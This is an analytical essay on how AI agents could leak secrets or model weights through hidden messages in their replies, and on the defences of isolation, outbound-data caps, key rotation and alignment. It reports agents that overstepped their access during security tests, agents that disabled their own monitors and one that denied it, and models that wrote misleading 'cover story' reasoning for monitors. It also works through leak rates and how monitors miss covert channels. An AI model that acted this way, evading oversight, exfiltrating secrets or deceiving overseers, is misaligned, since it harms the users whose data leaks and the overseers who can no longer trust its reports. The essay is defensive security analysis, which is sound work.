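A model can leak information much faster through free text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which covers the theft of weights through a model's replies, notes that some hiding schemes carry almost as many bits as the entropy of the reply. If a 1,000-token reply has 1,000 bits of entropy, the weights would fit into 8 billion replies. A very popular service could eventually send that many, although the thief would have to collect nearly all of them. Watermarking schemes, which hide a mark in text, carry only about one bit for every 128 bits of entropy, which would raise the number of replies to about a trillion.

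The large size of model weights protects them from being leaked only if no short secret gives access to them. An agent that leaked a 128-bit key over nine runs could let someone else copy the full terabyte of weights over an ordinary connection. A company relying on that protection therefore has to keep such keys away from its agents or make sure that a key alone isn't enough to get the weights.

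### What the 2026 incidents show about motive

The strategic argument also depends on the sender having a reason to leak. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many cases of agents working around restrictions. These cases provide some evidence about what causes such behaviour outside experiments designed to provoke it.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight, though its assessment of the fourth incident was only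 preliminary.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, in which internet access was deliberately enabled. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers further cases on real websites, which the company considers much less severe.

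The agents' motives are less clear in OpenAI's cases. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in October two of the company's agents disabled or weakened the systems monitoring them, and that one then denied it. OpenAI said it hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

None of these accounts reports hidden communication. The agent that denied removing its monitor made a false statement in plain language, which is deception but not steganography.

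*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the closest thing to a report of concealment. It draws on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, according to whom the two companies' most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written "cover story" reasoning for their monitors. The article doesn't describe any messages to outsiders. It also doesn't establish that a model worked through a problem inside disguised text, because a model that wrote down less of its reasoning would fit the same description.

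The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that agents don't send hidden messages, because an agent with an open internet connection doesn't need a covert channel. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a Claude instance was also working alone, so it had no partner to signal to. In July, however, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment.

Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This was a sensible way to find break-ins, but it would probably have missed a message hidden in ordinary text. Pandey and colleagues' proof implies that even a perfect record of messages might not have been enough to find one.

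The incidents are better explained by an agent pursuing its task too hard than by one with a separate plan. Such an agent could still leak a secret if that helped it finish the task. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models acted on their own motivations against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. A model trying to protect another could have a reason to leak information, and the other model could receive it.

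### Keeping secrets away from models with outside contact

A defender could ensure that no model both holds a secret and communicates with outsiders. If the communicating model never receives the secret, its output carries no information about it, however capable the model is and whatever its goals. This is the only approach that fully protects a yes-or-no fact without relying on the model's good behaviour.

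Isolation also addresses the failures seen in 2026. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity exercises without internet access by default, allowing a connection only to the model itself. The company has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. But isolation can fail. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

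Separating secret data from an agent whose actions outsiders can see would make the agent less useful, because it couldn't do any task that requires reading the data before choosing a visible action. For other tasks, the loss may be smaller than it seems. For example, a woman with epilepsy could keep her medical file away from her AI assistant and tell it only to book trains. A colleague would still see that she prefers trains, but the assistant couldn't reveal why.

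Some of the people Mills interviewed favour keeping the most advanced models inside the companies that build them. This would reduce the models' contact with the public but might leave them working close to their developers' secrets, including the weights. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Isolating a model can't remove what it memorised in training. Someone also eventually reads the model's output and acts on it, and that person connects the model to the outside world.

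### Capping capacity and accepting the remaining risk

For agents that need both secrets and outside contact, a cap on outbound data sets a definite limit on leakage, whatever the model's aims. It is most convincing as protection for weights, customer databases and other large collections. It also limits the damage from accidents, which so far seem much more common than deliberate signalling.

This approach suits secrets that can be replaced, such as a key, better than those that can't, such as the woman's diagnosis. But a key has to be changed well before all of it could leak. A 128-bit key takes nine runs to leak, and if a company changed it every eight runs, 120 bits could escape before each change, leaving only 2⁸ = 256 possibilities to try. Changing it every four runs would leave 68 unknown bits, or about 3 × 10²⁰ possibilities.

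A cap does not resolve the case in the strategic argument, where the secret is short, permanent and damaging. A tighter cap can slow such a leak but rarely prevents it, because the agent must be able to send something to be useful. Schroeder de Witt suggests designing systems to limit the harm even when a message gets through. For example, a bank might require independent evidence before acting on any tip about a borrower, which would make a secret bit less valuable to its recipient.

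Caps also give a defender time to notice a slow leak, but only if someone is looking. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two of the incidents it made public in October, both of which it had flagged as "critical". A budget that resets every day would give little protection over that period.

### Relying on the model's aims

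If neither separation nor a cap can stop a one-bit leak, the remaining defense is a model that doesn't try to leak. Schroeder de Witt argues that when agents can reason well and share enough knowledge, the only reliable restraint is having goals that rule out harming the customer. Such goals would protect short secrets as well as long ones, with little loss of usefulness.

Some evidence suggests that training can improve behaviour. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating, the model behaved much worse in simulations than the company's released models. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of the worst incident, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a 30% failure rate is too high for training to be the only defence. The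 rate comes from a test built to tempt the models, so it doesn't estimate how often they would leak a secret in normal use.

Developers also can't yet verify a model's aims. Anthropic's pre-release checks didn't indicate misalignment this severe. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning, which used no code, led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

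Training can make a model's aims harder to check. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid doing this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Skaf and colleagues' experiments with penalties on certain words suggest that this concern is reasonable.

Agents' incentives and shared knowledge might be easier to control than their aims. Schroeder de Witt proposes governing what agents know in common, but says it is unclear what tools could do this. One modest option would be to put different models on either side of a boundary. In Shirnin and Kudelya's game, different models exchanged concealed signals less reliably than copies of the same model did.

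Progress in AI may help agents that leak information more than it helps defenders. Schroeder de Witt expects better overseers mainly to improve monitoring and capacity limits, which don't stop an agent from leaking a single well-chosen bit, and better agents to coordinate more effectively. This seems too pessimistic about defenders, who could also use more capable models to redesign software so that fewer agents need to see secrets.
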